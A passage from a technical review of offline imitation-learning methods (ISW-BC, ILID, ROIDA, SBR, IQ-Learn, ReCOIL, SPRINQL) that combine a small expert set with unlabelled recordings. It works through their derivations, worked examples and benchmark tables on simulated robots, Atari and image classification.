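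Zhang and colleagues also ran DWBC with model-generated recordings as its unlabelled set. On Hopper, it beat cloning at every size of expert set, scoring 81.7 against 53.5 with 2% of the expert data. On HalfCheetah, it beat cloning with 2% of the data but did worse with more. With 10%, cloning scored 90.6 and DWBC 77.5. A minimum weight of 1.11 would have this effect, because poor recordings keep some influence even when the expert set is large enough to do without them. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the losses to the fact that DWBC cannot improve the model that generates the recordings.

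Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, trace part of the difficulty to the discriminator. They kept a million supplementary samples and varied the number of expert ones. When the two sets differed greatly in size, a standard discriminator learned slowly and unstably. Their remedy uses two cloned policies and a clustering of the states to estimate how likely each recording is under each set, then pulls the discriminator's output towards the ratio of the two estimates. This made the discriminator's training faster and steadier, especially with few expert samples. They used ISW-BC's form of discriminator, but DWBC faces the same imbalance on HalfCheetah, where it has 1,000 expert steps and 1,008,999 unlabelled ones. The remedy is also limited because it estimates expert behaviour from the same small expert set.

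## ISW-BC: weighting by a density ratio

There is no proof that DWBC's weights lead to the expert's policy. *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (Li et al.) introduces importance-sampling-weighted behaviour cloning (ISW-BC), which also trains a discriminator and then clones with weights, but chooses the weights so that the weighted data has the expert's distribution. The paper proves limits on how much return a learner can lose with ISW-BC, with plain cloning of all the data, and with cloning of the expert set alone.

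### Three bounds on the lost return

The imitation gap is the expert's expected return minus the learner's. Suppose that an expert $\pi_E$ supplies $N_E$ trajectories and another policy $\pi_\beta$, the behaviour policy, supplies $N_S$. Each trajectory has $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the problem has $\lvert S\rvert$ states, and the expert is deterministic. Li and colleagues write $\eta$ for the expert set's share of the pooled data, $N_E/(N_E+N_S)$. This differs from the expert fraction, which is the share of the unlabelled set that comes from the expert, so the table calls it $\eta_{\text{pool}}$. Up to constant factors, the bounds are:

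| Method | Largest imitation gap |
|---|---|
| Cloning the expert set | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert H^2}{N_E}$ |
| Cloning the pooled data | $(1-\eta_{\text{pool}})\big(J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_\beta)\big)+\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert H^2\log N}{N}$, with $N=N_E+N_S$ |
| ISW-BC | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert H^2}{N_E+N_S/\mu}$ |

With the expert set alone, the gap is inversely proportional to the number of expert trajectories and grows with the square of the task's length because errors compound. This is consistent with the linear growth that Foster and colleagues proved, because Li and colleagues' learner can use a different policy at every step.

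No run can lose more than $H$ points, so the first bound is capped at $H$, as *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) notes. With 100 states and 1,000 steps, the formula stays above that cap until there are 100,000 trajectories. The bounds are therefore useful for comparing how the methods scale but not for predicting scores.

In the last row, $\mu$ is the largest ratio of how often the expert makes a choice to how often the behaviour policy makes the same choice in the same state. In the running example, the expert picks A 90% of the time and the unlabelled set contains 41% A, so $\mu$ is 2.2. A hundred unlabelled recordings then count as about 46 expert ones, since both sets would include about 41 recordings of A. In longer tasks, $\mu$ depends on the state that the log covers worst. If the log visits one expert state a thousandth as often as the expert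 does, a thousand logged trajectories count as one in the bound, however useful they are elsewhere.

### A loss that more data does not remove

The first term in the bound for pooled cloning comes from the same averaging that limits GAIL. The second term is the error from estimating the average policy from a finite sample, and it is the only term that shrinks when more data is collected in the same proportions.

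In the running example, the lost reward is 0.49 under either definition of $\eta$. If $\eta$ is the expert fraction, 0.3, the other policy is the poor one and the loss is $0.7\times(0.9-0.2)$. If $\eta$ is the expert set's share of the pool, it is close to zero because the expert set is tiny. The behaviour policy is then the average policy behind the log, which earns 0.41, and the loss is $1\times(0.9-0.41)$. Mixing the definitions by combining $\eta=0.3$ with a reward of 0.41 would wrongly give 0.34.

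Li and colleagues use a worst-case example to prove that no better analysis could remove this term. In their example, every state leads back to itself, one action earns a point, and the others earn nothing. The expert always takes the good action and the behaviour policy never does, so the expert's return is $H$ and the behaviour policy's is 0. A learner that clones the pool takes the good action with probability $\eta_{\text{pool}}$ at every step and earns $\eta_{\text{pool}}H$. In states missing from the data it guesses, which could do better than cloning if the expert's share is very small. Li and colleagues account for this and still prove a loss of at least half of $(1-\eta_{\text{pool}})H$ once there are about 0.7 trajectories per state.

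Pooling can work better than using the expert set alone if the behaviour policy is nearly as good as the expert, because the permanent loss is then small and the benefit of the extra data can outweigh it.

### From a classifier to a density ratio

ISW-BC trains a discriminator $c$ with the expert set as positives and the pooled data as negatives. If $d_E$ and $d_U$ are the distributions of the two sources, the best discriminator $c^*$ gives their density ratio, which ISW-BC uses as the weight:

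$$w=\frac{d_E}{d_U}=\frac{c^*}{1-c^*}.$$

ISW-BC then trains the policy by behavioural cloning on the pooled data, using these weights. Each state-action pair contributes $d_U\cdot w\cdot\log\pi=d_E\log\pi$ to the objective, as it would if the expert had supplied all the data.

In the running example, weights of 2.2 for A and 0.17 for B restore the expert's 90% share of A. Wu and colleagues' confidence labels lead to the same weights, as does DemoDICE without the penalty that pulls its target towards the log.

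As in DemoDICE, the false negatives do no harm. The calculation needs them, because the weights are right only when the negatives have the same distribution as the data that the policy clones. If the hidden expert recordings were removed from the negatives, the weights would become 4.5 and 0.125, and the policy would pick A 96% of the time.

A false negative therefore does not always bias the policy, because the bias depends on how a method converts scores into weights. Using the discriminator's raw scores, 0.69 and 0.14, as weights would give 77% A. DWBC's formula for unlabelled data, $1/(1-c)$, equals ISW-BC's weight plus one, so with this discriminator DWBC would copy the expert and the log equally, giving 66% A.

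Li and colleagues add an optional threshold $\delta$ and set any recording's weight to zero if it falls below $\delta$. In the running example, $\delta=1$ would remove every recording of B, so the policy would always choose A.

### A perfect discriminator that learns nothing new

The derivation assumes unlimited data. With finite data, Li and colleagues prove a surprising negative result about tabular discriminators, which store a separate score for each state-action pair. The best tabular discriminator uses the observed frequencies $\hat d_E$ and $\hat d_U$, so a pair's contribution to cloning is

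$$\hat d_U\cdot\frac{\hat d_E}{\hat d_U}=\hat d_E.$$

This is the same cancellation as before, but now it leaves only the frequencies in the expert set, so good behaviour found only in the supplementary data gets no weight. With $\delta=0$, ISW-BC is therefore the same as plain cloning of the expert set, however many supplementary trajectories are added.

The discriminator can only help if it generalises, which means giving a high score to a pair because it resembles expert pairs, even though training labelled it as negative. Li and colleagues study this with a logistic discriminator,

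$$c(s,a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle}},$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and $\theta$ contains the learned coefficients. There are fewer features than state-action pairs, so the discriminator cannot score every pair independently. The weight is simply $e^{\langle\phi,\theta\rangle}$.

They assume that some setting $\bar\theta$ of the coefficients separates expert-style pairs, wherever they appear, from all other pairs. Training won't necessarily find $\bar\theta$, because it treats the expert-style pairs in the supplementary data as negatives. The proof handles this in two steps:

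1. The training loss rises at least quadratically away from its minimum. If $\bar\theta$ has a loss close to the minimum, the trained coefficients must therefore be close to $\bar\theta$.
2. A small change in the coefficients can reduce the margin between the two groups only slightly, so the trained discriminator still separates them.

A suitable threshold $\delta$ then keeps every expert-style pair and removes the rest. The learner can make mistakes only in states where no recording shows the expert's action, which leads to the bound with $\mu$.

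The paper's numerical example has two expert pairs, with features $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. The supplementary data contains a good pair at $(-\tfrac12,0)$ and a bad one at $(0,-\tfrac12)$. Training gives $\theta\approx(-0.31,0.99)$, so the good pair has a weight of $e^{0.155}=1.17$ and the bad pair $e^{-0.50}=0.61$. Although training treated both as negatives, the good pair gets a larger weight because its feature vector points in the same direction as that of the expert pair at $(-1,0)$.

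The example also shows how much the guarantee relies on the threshold $\delta$. Without a threshold, the bad pair keeps more than half the weight of the good pair. Li and colleagues acknowledge that users won't normally know the right $\delta$, and they set it to zero in their experiments. They also give no method for finding suitable features, leaving that to the neural network.

### Robots, video games and pictures

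Li and colleagues first tested ISW-BC on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with one expert trajectory and three kinds of supplementary data. "Full replay" is the expert's whole training history, about a million steps. "Noisy expert" has ten clean expert trajectories and five with random actions in place of the recorded ones. The third kind mixes ten expert trajectories with ten from a random policy.

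The next experiments used five Atari video games, where the learner works from images and the environment sometimes repeats the previous action. The supplementary dataset was four times as large as the expert dataset, and in the noisy version a quarter of the supplementary data had random action labels. The table gives average normalised returns.

| Test | BC, expert set | BC, pooled data | DemoDICE | DWBC | ISW-BC |
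|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies, full replay | 38 | 92 | 94 | 44 | 94 |
| Bodies, noisy expert | 38 | 35 | 49 | 62 | 69 |
| Bodies, expert and random | 38 | 51 | 83 | 59 | 88 |
| Atari, full replay | 32 | 50 | 48 | 7 | 50 |
| Atari, noisy expert | 32 | 27 | 31 | 16 | 36 |

ISW-BC has the highest average in every row, counting two ties. The full-replay tests are weak evidence about filtering, because pooled cloning does almost as well on them. The expert learned quickly, so its training history is mostly expert-level behaviour. DWBC's low score on the bodies may come from its separate, heavily weighted term for the expert set, which has only one trajectory here.

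In the other two tests on simulated bodies, the unlabelled data included ten clean expert trajectories. ISW-BC scored 88 when these were mixed with random trajectories, but only 69 when they were mixed with mislabelled ones. A random policy mostly visits states that the expert avoids, so its data is easy to recognise. The mislabelled trajectories visit the same states as the expert but have the wrong actions, so the discriminator can only distinguish them by their actions.

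ISW-BC's lead in the noisy test also depends on the simulated robot. Its return was 9,284 on HalfCheetah, against 6,020 for the next best method, and it also had the highest return on Walker2d. But DWBC did better on Hopper, with 3,317 against 2,624, and slightly better on Ant. Li and colleagues prove that mislabelled trajectories need not cause a permanent loss and that ISW-BC's bound in this test depends on the 11 clean trajectories in the pool. They did not train a policy on those 11 alone, which would have shown how much of the available benefit ISW-BC achieved.

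The gain on noisy Atari data was small, 36 against 32 for cloning the expert set, and required tuning. A discriminator with its own image-processing network did worse than one that reused the policy's features. Li and colleagues think a separate network fits irrelevant background details, the same problem that TRAIL addresses. The result also fits their theory, in which everything depends on the features. They limited the weights to at most 5, and in the noisy test to at least 0.2, so bad recordings kept some influence. One hidden layer worked best on full replay and three on noisy data, and they have no good explanation for the difference. Someone with only a fixed log couldn't run the games to find out which depth to use.

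The last experiment was image classification, which is imitation learning with a single step and no dynamics, like the running example. The data contains pictures of ten kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick doodles. Each style in turn served as the expert set, with the other five as supplementary data. Average accuracy was 84.1% with the expert style alone, 83.6% with all the data, 84.8% with DWBC and 85.2% with ISW-BC. ISW-BC improved on the expert style alone for every style except doodles, where accuracy fell from 85.6% to 85.0%. The supplementary labels are correct, so this test measures the effect of unfamiliar inputs, not bad actions.

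### Useful behaviour that looks different

Even with a perfect discriminator, ISW-BC gives zero weight to anything the expert never does. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) object in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* that this discards much of the useful information in a log. An expert that stays on course never demonstrates how to get back on course, so any examples of this in the log get no weight.

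Their method, ILID, credits an action if it leads to a state that the expert visits, whatever the action itself looks like:

1. Train a discriminator on states alone, with expert states as positives and pooled states as negatives. Mark every logged state that scores above 0.2, which means that the expert visits it at least a quarter as often as the pooled data does.
2. For each marked state, collect the 20 state-action pairs that came before it in the same recording.
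3. Train the policy with ISW-BC's objective, and add a cloning term for the collected pairs. This term applies only in states that score 0.2 or less.

The restriction in step 3 matters because several actions may lead from one expert state to another. Where the expert's own choice is known, copying the alternatives would interfere with learning that choice. Training became unstable when Yue and colleagues removed the restriction.

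They support the idea with a theorem for deterministic environments. Suppose the log contains plenty of transitions that lead from unfamiliar starting states to the expert's starting states. With $N_E$ expert trajectories, the lost return is then at most about

$$(\Delta+1)\sqrt{\frac{\lvert S\rvert}{e\,N_E}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest difference in the expert's return between two starting states and $e$ is Euler's number. The corresponding bound for plain cloning is proportional to $\lvert S\rvert H/N_E$. Yue and colleagues emphasise that $H$ does not appear in their bound, but $\Delta$ can itself grow with $H$ if some starting positions are much worse than others. The theorem also covers only a single step back to familiar ground, while the algorithm uses 20.

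The ILID experiments covered 21 tasks with 1,000 imperfect trajectories each. The expert set contained one trajectory for each simulated-body or maze task, ten for each hand or kitchen task, and 25 for each task with camera images. The table averages the published normalised returns within each group of tasks.

| Tasks | BC, expert set | DWBC | ISW-BC | ILID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bodies (4) | 2.2 | 37.2 | 38.2 | 55.6 |
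| Simulated hand (4) | 11.8 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 45.1 |
| Ant in a maze (3) | 1.3 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 58.9 |
| Kitchen (3) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 38.4 |
| Bodies, from images (4) | 15.9 | 18.9 | 21.5 | 48.4 |
| Robot arm, from images (3) | 21.4 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 55.7 |

ILID did best on every task except Hopper, where DWBC scored 78.3 and ILID 68.9. The maze and kitchen results fit ILID's rationale best, since success on those tasks often requires combining parts of different demonstrations.

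The first row needs more caution. Its supplementary data comes from a random policy and contains no expert runs, so ISW-BC should have had almost nothing to add to the single expert trajectory. Yet it scored 38.2, while cloning scored 2.2. Some side effect of the weighting, such as less overfitting, may explain the difference. If so, part of ILID's lead over cloning could have the same cause, since ILID includes ISW-BC's objective. Cloning from one trajectory also scored much higher in Li and colleagues' tests, averaging 38.

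The ablations support the selection rule more directly. Performance dropped when Yue and colleagues added all the imperfect data instead of the selected pairs. It rose as they selected pairs from further back before each marked state, then levelled off. ILID took about 40 minutes to train, compared with 30 for plain cloning.

ILID still requires the log to contain some of the expert's states. It also gives all 20 preceding actions the same credit, so actions on a detour count as much as those on a direct route.

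### Varying the amount of hidden expert data

*Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) introduces ROIDA, a method designed to work whether a log contains a lot of expert behaviour or none, since users don't know this in advance. ROIDA trains a classifier with Kiryo and colleagues' PU loss and uses the log-odds of its output as a reward. It then applies weighted cloning to recordings with a reward above 1. A value function trained on all the data also steers the policy towards states with high rewards, which should help where no good action is available to copy. This function accounts for only the next few steps because its discount factor is 0.5.

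Unlike DWBC's own experiments, the tests keep the expert set fixed and change only the number of expert trajectories hidden in the log. The logs contained about 1,000 poor trajectories, and the expert sets had five trajectories for the simulated bodies and 50 for the hand tasks. Averaged over four tasks in each group, the normalised returns were:

| Tasks | Hidden expert trajectories | BC, expert set | ORIL | DemoDICE | DWBC | ROIDA |
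|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0 | 59.4 | 11.3 | 48.9 | 62.2 | 68.7 |
| Bodies | 3 | 59.4 | 14.3 | 53.5 | 67.9 | 72.9 |
| Bodies | 5 | 59.4 | 16.9 | 56.7 | 70.8 | 74.7 |
| Hand | 0 | 46.4 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 52.9 | 72.6 |
| Hand | 30 | 46.4 | 15.0 | 19.9 | 66.2 | 73.0 |
| Hand | 50 | 46.4 | 12.0 | 21.3 | 72.1 | 76.7 |

ROIDA was best in 21 of the 24 settings. Its advantage over DWBC is largest on the hand tasks when the log contains no expert trajectories, where it scores 72.6 to DWBC's 52.9, and shrinks as hidden expert data becomes available. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the value function, but their main ablation never removes it, so its contribution is uncertain. They did not compare ROIDA with ISW-BC.

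Another ablation measures the cost of false negatives quite directly. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the PU classifier with an ordinary one that treats the whole log as negative. Averaged over the simulated bodies, the results were:

| Hidden expert trajectories | PU classifier | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 74.7 | 68.3 |

When the log contained no hidden trajectories, the classifiers did equally well. With five hidden trajectories, using the ordinary classifier lowered the score by about six points, although scores often varied by more than that between training runs. ISW-BC's argument that false negatives cancel does not apply to ROIDA, because ROIDA weights recordings by the logarithm of the ratio and drops those below a fixed threshold. A uniformly lower ratio therefore removes good recordings from ROIDA's cloning term, but would leave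 ISW-BC's policy unchanged.

ROIDA assumes an expert fraction of 0.5. On Hopper the true fraction was never above 0.19, and lowering the assumed fraction to 0.3 raised the average score from 86.6 to 89.9. Replacing the learned reward with the true reward raised it to 99.2, so errors in the reward mattered more than the assumed fraction.

### Joining pieces of different recordings

ILID works backwards from an expert state within a single recording. It does not use a recording that ends just short of the expert's path, even if another recording starts where that one ended and reaches the path. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (Wang, Mei et al., 2025) presents a method that searches across recordings instead.

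State-based behaviour retrieval (SBR) first trains a network to compress each state into a short list of numbers from which it can predict later states. The distance between two such lists measures how similar the states are. SBR then searches the logged data in rounds. In the first round, it finds states that resemble an expert state and collects the state and action just before each one, unless that earlier state is already expert-like. The collected states are added to the targets for the next round. After several rounds, the collection includes routes to the expert's path that no single recording contains. The policy clones these pairs together with the expert set, with less weight on pairs from later rounds because they may be further from expert behaviour.

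In one of the paper's examples, a robot should pour water into a purple cup, but in a failed attempt it pours into a blue one. The early part of that run, in which the robot picks up the teapot and carries it towards the cups, is still worth copying. Labelling the whole run as a failure would mean discarding that part too.

The search depends on the similarity measure. If two states look alike but no action connects them, the method joins recordings into a route that the robot can't follow, and later rounds build on the error. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* reduces this effect with the lower weights, while *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) proposes rewriting robot data with verified local stitches.

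Wang and colleagues tested SBR on simulated mazes, bodies and hands, and on a real robot arm that poured tea and cleaned a whiteboard. They found that it performed and generalised better than earlier imitation methods.

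## ReCOIL and soft-Q methods: imitation without a discriminator

A discriminator trained on one expert trajectory and a million unlabelled steps can memorise the expert set, and every later stage of training then uses its scores. Another family of methods omits the discriminator and learns a single value function from the recorded data. IQ-Learn does this with expert data alone, and ReCOIL extends the approach to unlabelled data.

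### IQ-Learn: a reward and a policy from one function

Inverse reinforcement learning normally searches for a reward and a policy together, which makes the problem adversarial. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, replace both with one function, $Q(s,a)$. They use a form of reinforcement learning that pays the learner a small bonus for keeping its actions random. In this setting the best policy for a given $Q$ has a closed form, and so does the value of a state:

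$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ also determines the reward that would justify it, $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. Because each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward, a search over $Q$ covers every possible reward, and the inner search for a policy disappears. (With continuous actions nobody can compute the sum, so a second network has to approximate the policy.)

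If the method measures the distance between occupancies by the $\chi^2$ divergence, the loss for a fixed set of expert recordings is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]+c\,\mathbb{E}_{d_E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big],$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the second term. By the formula for the policy, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is just $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Offline IQ-Learn is therefore behaviour cloning plus a penalty on large implied rewards. The penalty is what connects one step to the next, because it pulls the score of each recorded pair towards the discounted value of the state that followed. In the running example there is no next step, so it only makes the policy more random: with $c=0.1$, the learner picks A 87% of the time instead of 90%.

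With one expert trajectory and no interaction with the environment, IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot, a simple task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. On the simulated bodies, it also learned from one trajectory but could interact with the environment. Its return on Humanoid was 5,227, compared with 645 for ValueDICE and 5,313 for the expert. On fixed D4RL logs, however, Liu and colleagues found that IQ-Learn's normalised return averaged 22.0, less than half of ValueDICE's.

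### Why the unlabelled set has no place in it

Both terms of the loss are averages over expert data. Adding an unlabelled set to the expert set contaminates the target, so the optimum in the running example moves to the mixture's 41% A.

Hoang and colleagues ran IQ-Learn on both expert and pooled data while testing SPRINQL, their method for graded data. On a task where a robot arm has to reach a target position, IQ-Learn scored 97.7 with the expert set alone and 5.7 with the pooled data. Its average score over five simulated bodies fell from −0.8 to −12.7. Besides the contamination, training must also have become unstable, because a policy that matched the mixture would have achieved the mixture's average return, and plain cloning of the same pooled data averaged 31.1 on those bodies.

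A safer way to use other data is through the average value of the starting states, which appears in Garg and colleagues' objective before they simplify it for fixed data. By the telescoping argument behind ValueDICE, this term equals the average of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ over the transitions of any policy. Garg and colleagues use this identity to stabilise online training with the learner's own experience. But because the two sides are equal, the extra transitions add no information about which actions are good. The values of all later states cancel, so the exact objective does not determine what to do in a state that only the unlabelled set contains.

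### ReCOIL: the same data on both sides

*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) shows that IQ-Learn and the DICE methods solve versions of the same problem, maximising a reward while staying close to some reference data. IQ-Learn sets the reward to zero and uses the expert's data as the reference. DemoDICE and SMODICE use the unlabelled data as the reference, so they need a reward to point the learner towards the expert. Obtaining that reward requires the discriminator and the coverage condition.

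Their own method, ReCOIL, changes the two distributions that the learner has to match:

$$d_{\text{mix}}=\beta\,d+(1-\beta)\,d_U,\qquad d^E_{\text{mix}}=\beta\,d_E+(1-\beta)\,d_U.$$

Here $d$ is the learner's occupancy, $d_U$ is the distribution of the unlabelled set, and $\beta$ is a fixed share between 0 and 1. As with ValueDICE's replay term, adding the same data to both sides does not change the exact solution, which is $d=d_E$ whatever the quality of the unlabelled set.

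Measuring the distance between the mixtures would still require samples from $d$. Sikchi and colleagues remove this requirement by passing to the dual problem, in which a multiplier on each constraint replaces the occupancy as the unknown:

1. Attach a multiplier $Q(s,a)$ to the flow condition for each state-action pair, and write $\delta(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)$, where the policy chooses $a'$. The problem now contains $\beta(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi}[Q]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_d[\delta]$ minus the divergence between the mixtures.
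2. Add and subtract $(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[\delta]$. The added part combines with $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_d[\delta]$ to give an average over the learner's mixture, so $d$ no longer appears on its own.
3. For a fixed $Q$, the best learner's mixture has a closed form. Substituting it leaves an average over the expert's mixture, which consists entirely of recordings.

The result is

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\;\beta(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi}[Q]+\mathbb{E}_{d^E_{\text{mix}}}\big[f^*(\delta)\big]-(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[\delta],$$

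where $f^*$ depends on the choice of divergence. For $\chi^2$ it is $f^*(y)=y+y^2/4$. The linear terms for the unlabelled data then cancel, and the flow condition merges the starting states with the states that follow expert actions. This leaves

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E,\,a\sim\pi}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[Q]\Big)+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E_{\text{mix}}}\big[\delta^2\big].$$

The first part of the loss lowers the score $Q$ for the learner's actions and raises it for the expert's. The squared term pushes the score of each state-action pair towards the discounted score of the next. The unlabelled data enters the loss only through this term, and it is useful because a suboptimal demonstration that returns to the expert's path gains a high score from the states it reaches.

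In the running example, with $\beta=0.5$ and a learner that picks A 41% of the time, the best scores are 0.75 for A and −1.42 for B, so the learner shifts towards A. When it picks A 90% of the time, both scores are zero and it stops shifting. If it went past 90%, B would score higher than A.

### What the practical version changes

The loss that Sikchi and colleagues train is slightly different. It lowers the scores of the learner's actions in unlabelled states instead of expert states:

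$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_U,\,a\sim\pi}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{d_E}[Q]\Big)+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{d^E_{\text{mix}}}\big[\delta^2\big].$$

This matches the ReCOIL paper's description of the method as giving low scores to suboptimal data and high scores to expert data. The paper justifies this by treating the unlabelled states as possible starting states. But starting states have a weight of only $1-\gamma$ in the derivation, or 1% if $\gamma$ is 0.99, while the practical loss gives the unlabelled states all the weight.

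The change brings back a weak form of the false negative, which the exact objective avoids. When the learner copies the expert in a state from a hidden expert run, the changed objective lowers that action's score. The score rises again only if the state is also in the expert set or the consistency term carries a high score back from later states.

ReCOIL also avoids choosing unfamiliar actions, whose scores could be wrong. It estimates each state's value $V$ as roughly the highest score $Q$ among recorded actions. The final policy is again a weighted clone of the combined data, with weights proportional to $e^{\alpha(Q-V)}$. With $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=3$, the setting for simulated bodies, this cloning step lowers the share of A in the running example from 90% to 83%, because the data is 66% A before reweighting.

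The scores could also grow without limit during training. Sikchi and colleagues prevent this by pulling the expert's scores towards 200. This stabilises training but moves the algorithm further from the derivation.

Their performance guarantee has a similar gap. It bounds the loss relative to the best policy that rarely leaves the states and actions in the two datasets combined, which is an improvement on requiring the unlabelled set to cover the expert by itself. However, the proof is for a related method that learns state values, with $\beta$ close to 1, where the unlabelled data has almost no weight. They left testing that method to later work.

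### Recovering a known policy's visits

Sikchi and colleagues used a small experiment to test the mathematics separately from the training tricks. From a starting state, the learner moves to one of five states and stays there. They fixed a policy whose visit frequencies they knew, then used each method to estimate those frequencies from the expert and unlabelled data. Over 100 random seeds, ReCOIL recovered them perfectly. A method that used only expert data and one that relied on coverage both failed.

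The running example shows why. With the 41% learner, the scores imply that A is 0.626 times as common in the learner's mixture as in the expert's. The expert's mixture is 65.5% A, so the learner's is 41% A, and subtracting the known unlabelled half leaves 41% for the learner. The calculation works as long as each pair the policy visits appears in at least one of the two datasets. IQ-Learn's ratio fails on pairs the expert never visits, and a coverage-based ratio fails on pairs missing from the unlabelled set.

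The test is good evidence for the derivation, but it doesn't show whether ReCOIL works on a walking robot, because with so few states there is nothing for a network to memorise or generalise.

### The comparison on D4RL

Sikchi and colleagues gave each method one expert trajectory and an unlabelled set that combined about a million steps of random or medium-quality behaviour with either 200 or 30 expert demonstrations. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over seven training runs and rounded. The expert scores 111 on Hopper, 89 on HalfCheetah, 107 on Walker2d and 131 on Ant.

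| Unlabelled set | Body | ORIL | SMODICE | IQ-Learn | BC, all data | ReCOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 200 expert | Hopper | 74 | 102 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| | HalfCheetah | 60 | 80 | 5 | 2 | 80 |
| | Walker2d | 3 | 106 | 1 | 1 | 102 |
| | Ant | 74 | 127 | 42 | 31 | 127 |
| Random, 30 expert | Hopper | 42 | 60 | 1 | 3 | 98 |
| | HalfCheetah | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 77 |
| | Walker2d | 3 | 107 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
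| | Ant | 25 | −6 | 33 | 35 | 67 |
| Medium, 200 expert | Hopper | 62 | 50 | 13 | 59 | 89 |
| | HalfCheetah | 55 | 60 | 26 | 42 | 81 |
| | Walker2d | 8 | 3 | 59 | 73 | 109 |
| | Ant | 103 | 105 | 37 | 95 | 120 |
| Medium, 30 expert | Hopper | 17 | 48 | 11 | 47 | 50 |
| | HalfCheetah | 43 | 46 | 26 | 42 | 76 |
| | Walker2d | 7 | 6 | 73 | 70 | 91 |

The table omits the published results for Ant with medium data and 30 expert demonstrations, where ReCOIL scored 110. ORIL's mean and standard deviation are identical to SMODICE's in that row, which looks like a copying error.

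With random data and 200 expert demonstrations, ReCOIL and SMODICE score about the same. With only 30 expert demonstrations, SMODICE falls from 80 to 2 on HalfCheetah and from 127 to −6 on Ant, while ReCOIL keeps most of its score on HalfCheetah and about half on Ant. Sikchi and colleagues expect this from a method that needs less coverage. The exception is Walker2d, where SMODICE scores 107 with 30 expert demonstrations and ReCOIL scores 83. On Hopper with medium data and 30 expert demonstrations, another baseline, RCE, averages 66 against ReCOIL's 50, though its scores vary widely between runs.

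The remaining tests used a simulated hand and the kitchen task. For the hand, the unlabelled set combined 30 expert demonstrations with recordings from either cloned policies or people.

| Unlabelled set | Task | ORIL | SMODICE | IQ-Learn | BC, all data | ReCOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned and expert | Pen | −3 | −3 | 2 | 35 | 95 |
| | Door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 103 |
| | Hammer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 96 |
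| | Relocate | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Human and expert | Pen | −3 | −2 | 14 | 91 | 104 |
| | Door | 0 | 0 | 6 | 104 | 105 |
| | Hammer | 2 | 0 | 5 | 123 | 125 |
| | Relocate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 | 92 |
| Partial and expert | Kitchen | 0 | 39 | 0 | 46 | 60 |
| Mixed and expert | Kitchen | 0 | 43 | 0 | 42 | 52 |

ReCOIL's results are most impressive in the tests with cloned data, because no other method performs nearly as well. With human data, plain behavioural cloning on all the demonstrations nearly matches ReCOIL on the door and hammer tasks. Cloning is unlikely to reach the expert's level unless most of the combined data is good, so these tests provide little evidence about filtering out bad behaviour.

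A failure in the value function, or a poor choice of settings, seems more likely to explain the SMODICE baseline's failure on the hand tasks than the overfitted discriminator that Sikchi and colleagues blame. If overfitting gave every unlabelled recording the same weight, SMODICE would become plain cloning, which scores 91 on the human pen data. If it put all the weight on the known expert trajectory, SMODICE would resemble cloning of that trajectory, which scores 14. SMODICE scored −2, lower than either. The same applies to Walker2d with medium data, where SMODICE scores 3 and plain cloning 73.

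The methods were not tuned equally either. Sikchi and colleagues ran the baselines with the settings published with SMODICE, but tuned one of ReCOIL's settings for each environment, choosing from three values. They also ran ORIL with TD3-BC instead of CRR, the algorithm it was designed for. Besides having no discriminator, ReCOIL differs from SMODICE in its value estimates, network design and final cloning step, and no experiment tested ReCOIL's training procedure with a discriminator's reward. The tables are strong evidence that ReCOIL works on these mixtures, but much weaker evidence that removing the discriminator is the reason.

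### SPRINQL: using grades

ReCOIL treats all the data in the unlabelled set alike. SPRINQL builds on IQ-Learn but matches a weighted blend of demonstration sets graded by quality, and this blending by itself contaminates the target. In the running example, a weight of 0.7 on the expert and 0.3 on the poor policy gives a target that is 69% A.

SPRINQL therefore adds a second source of guidance, a reference reward $\bar r(s,a)$ that it learns from the grades. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reference reward of a trajectory $\tau$, training makes the better of two trajectories likely to win under

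$$P(\tau_j\text{ beats }\tau_i)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}.$$

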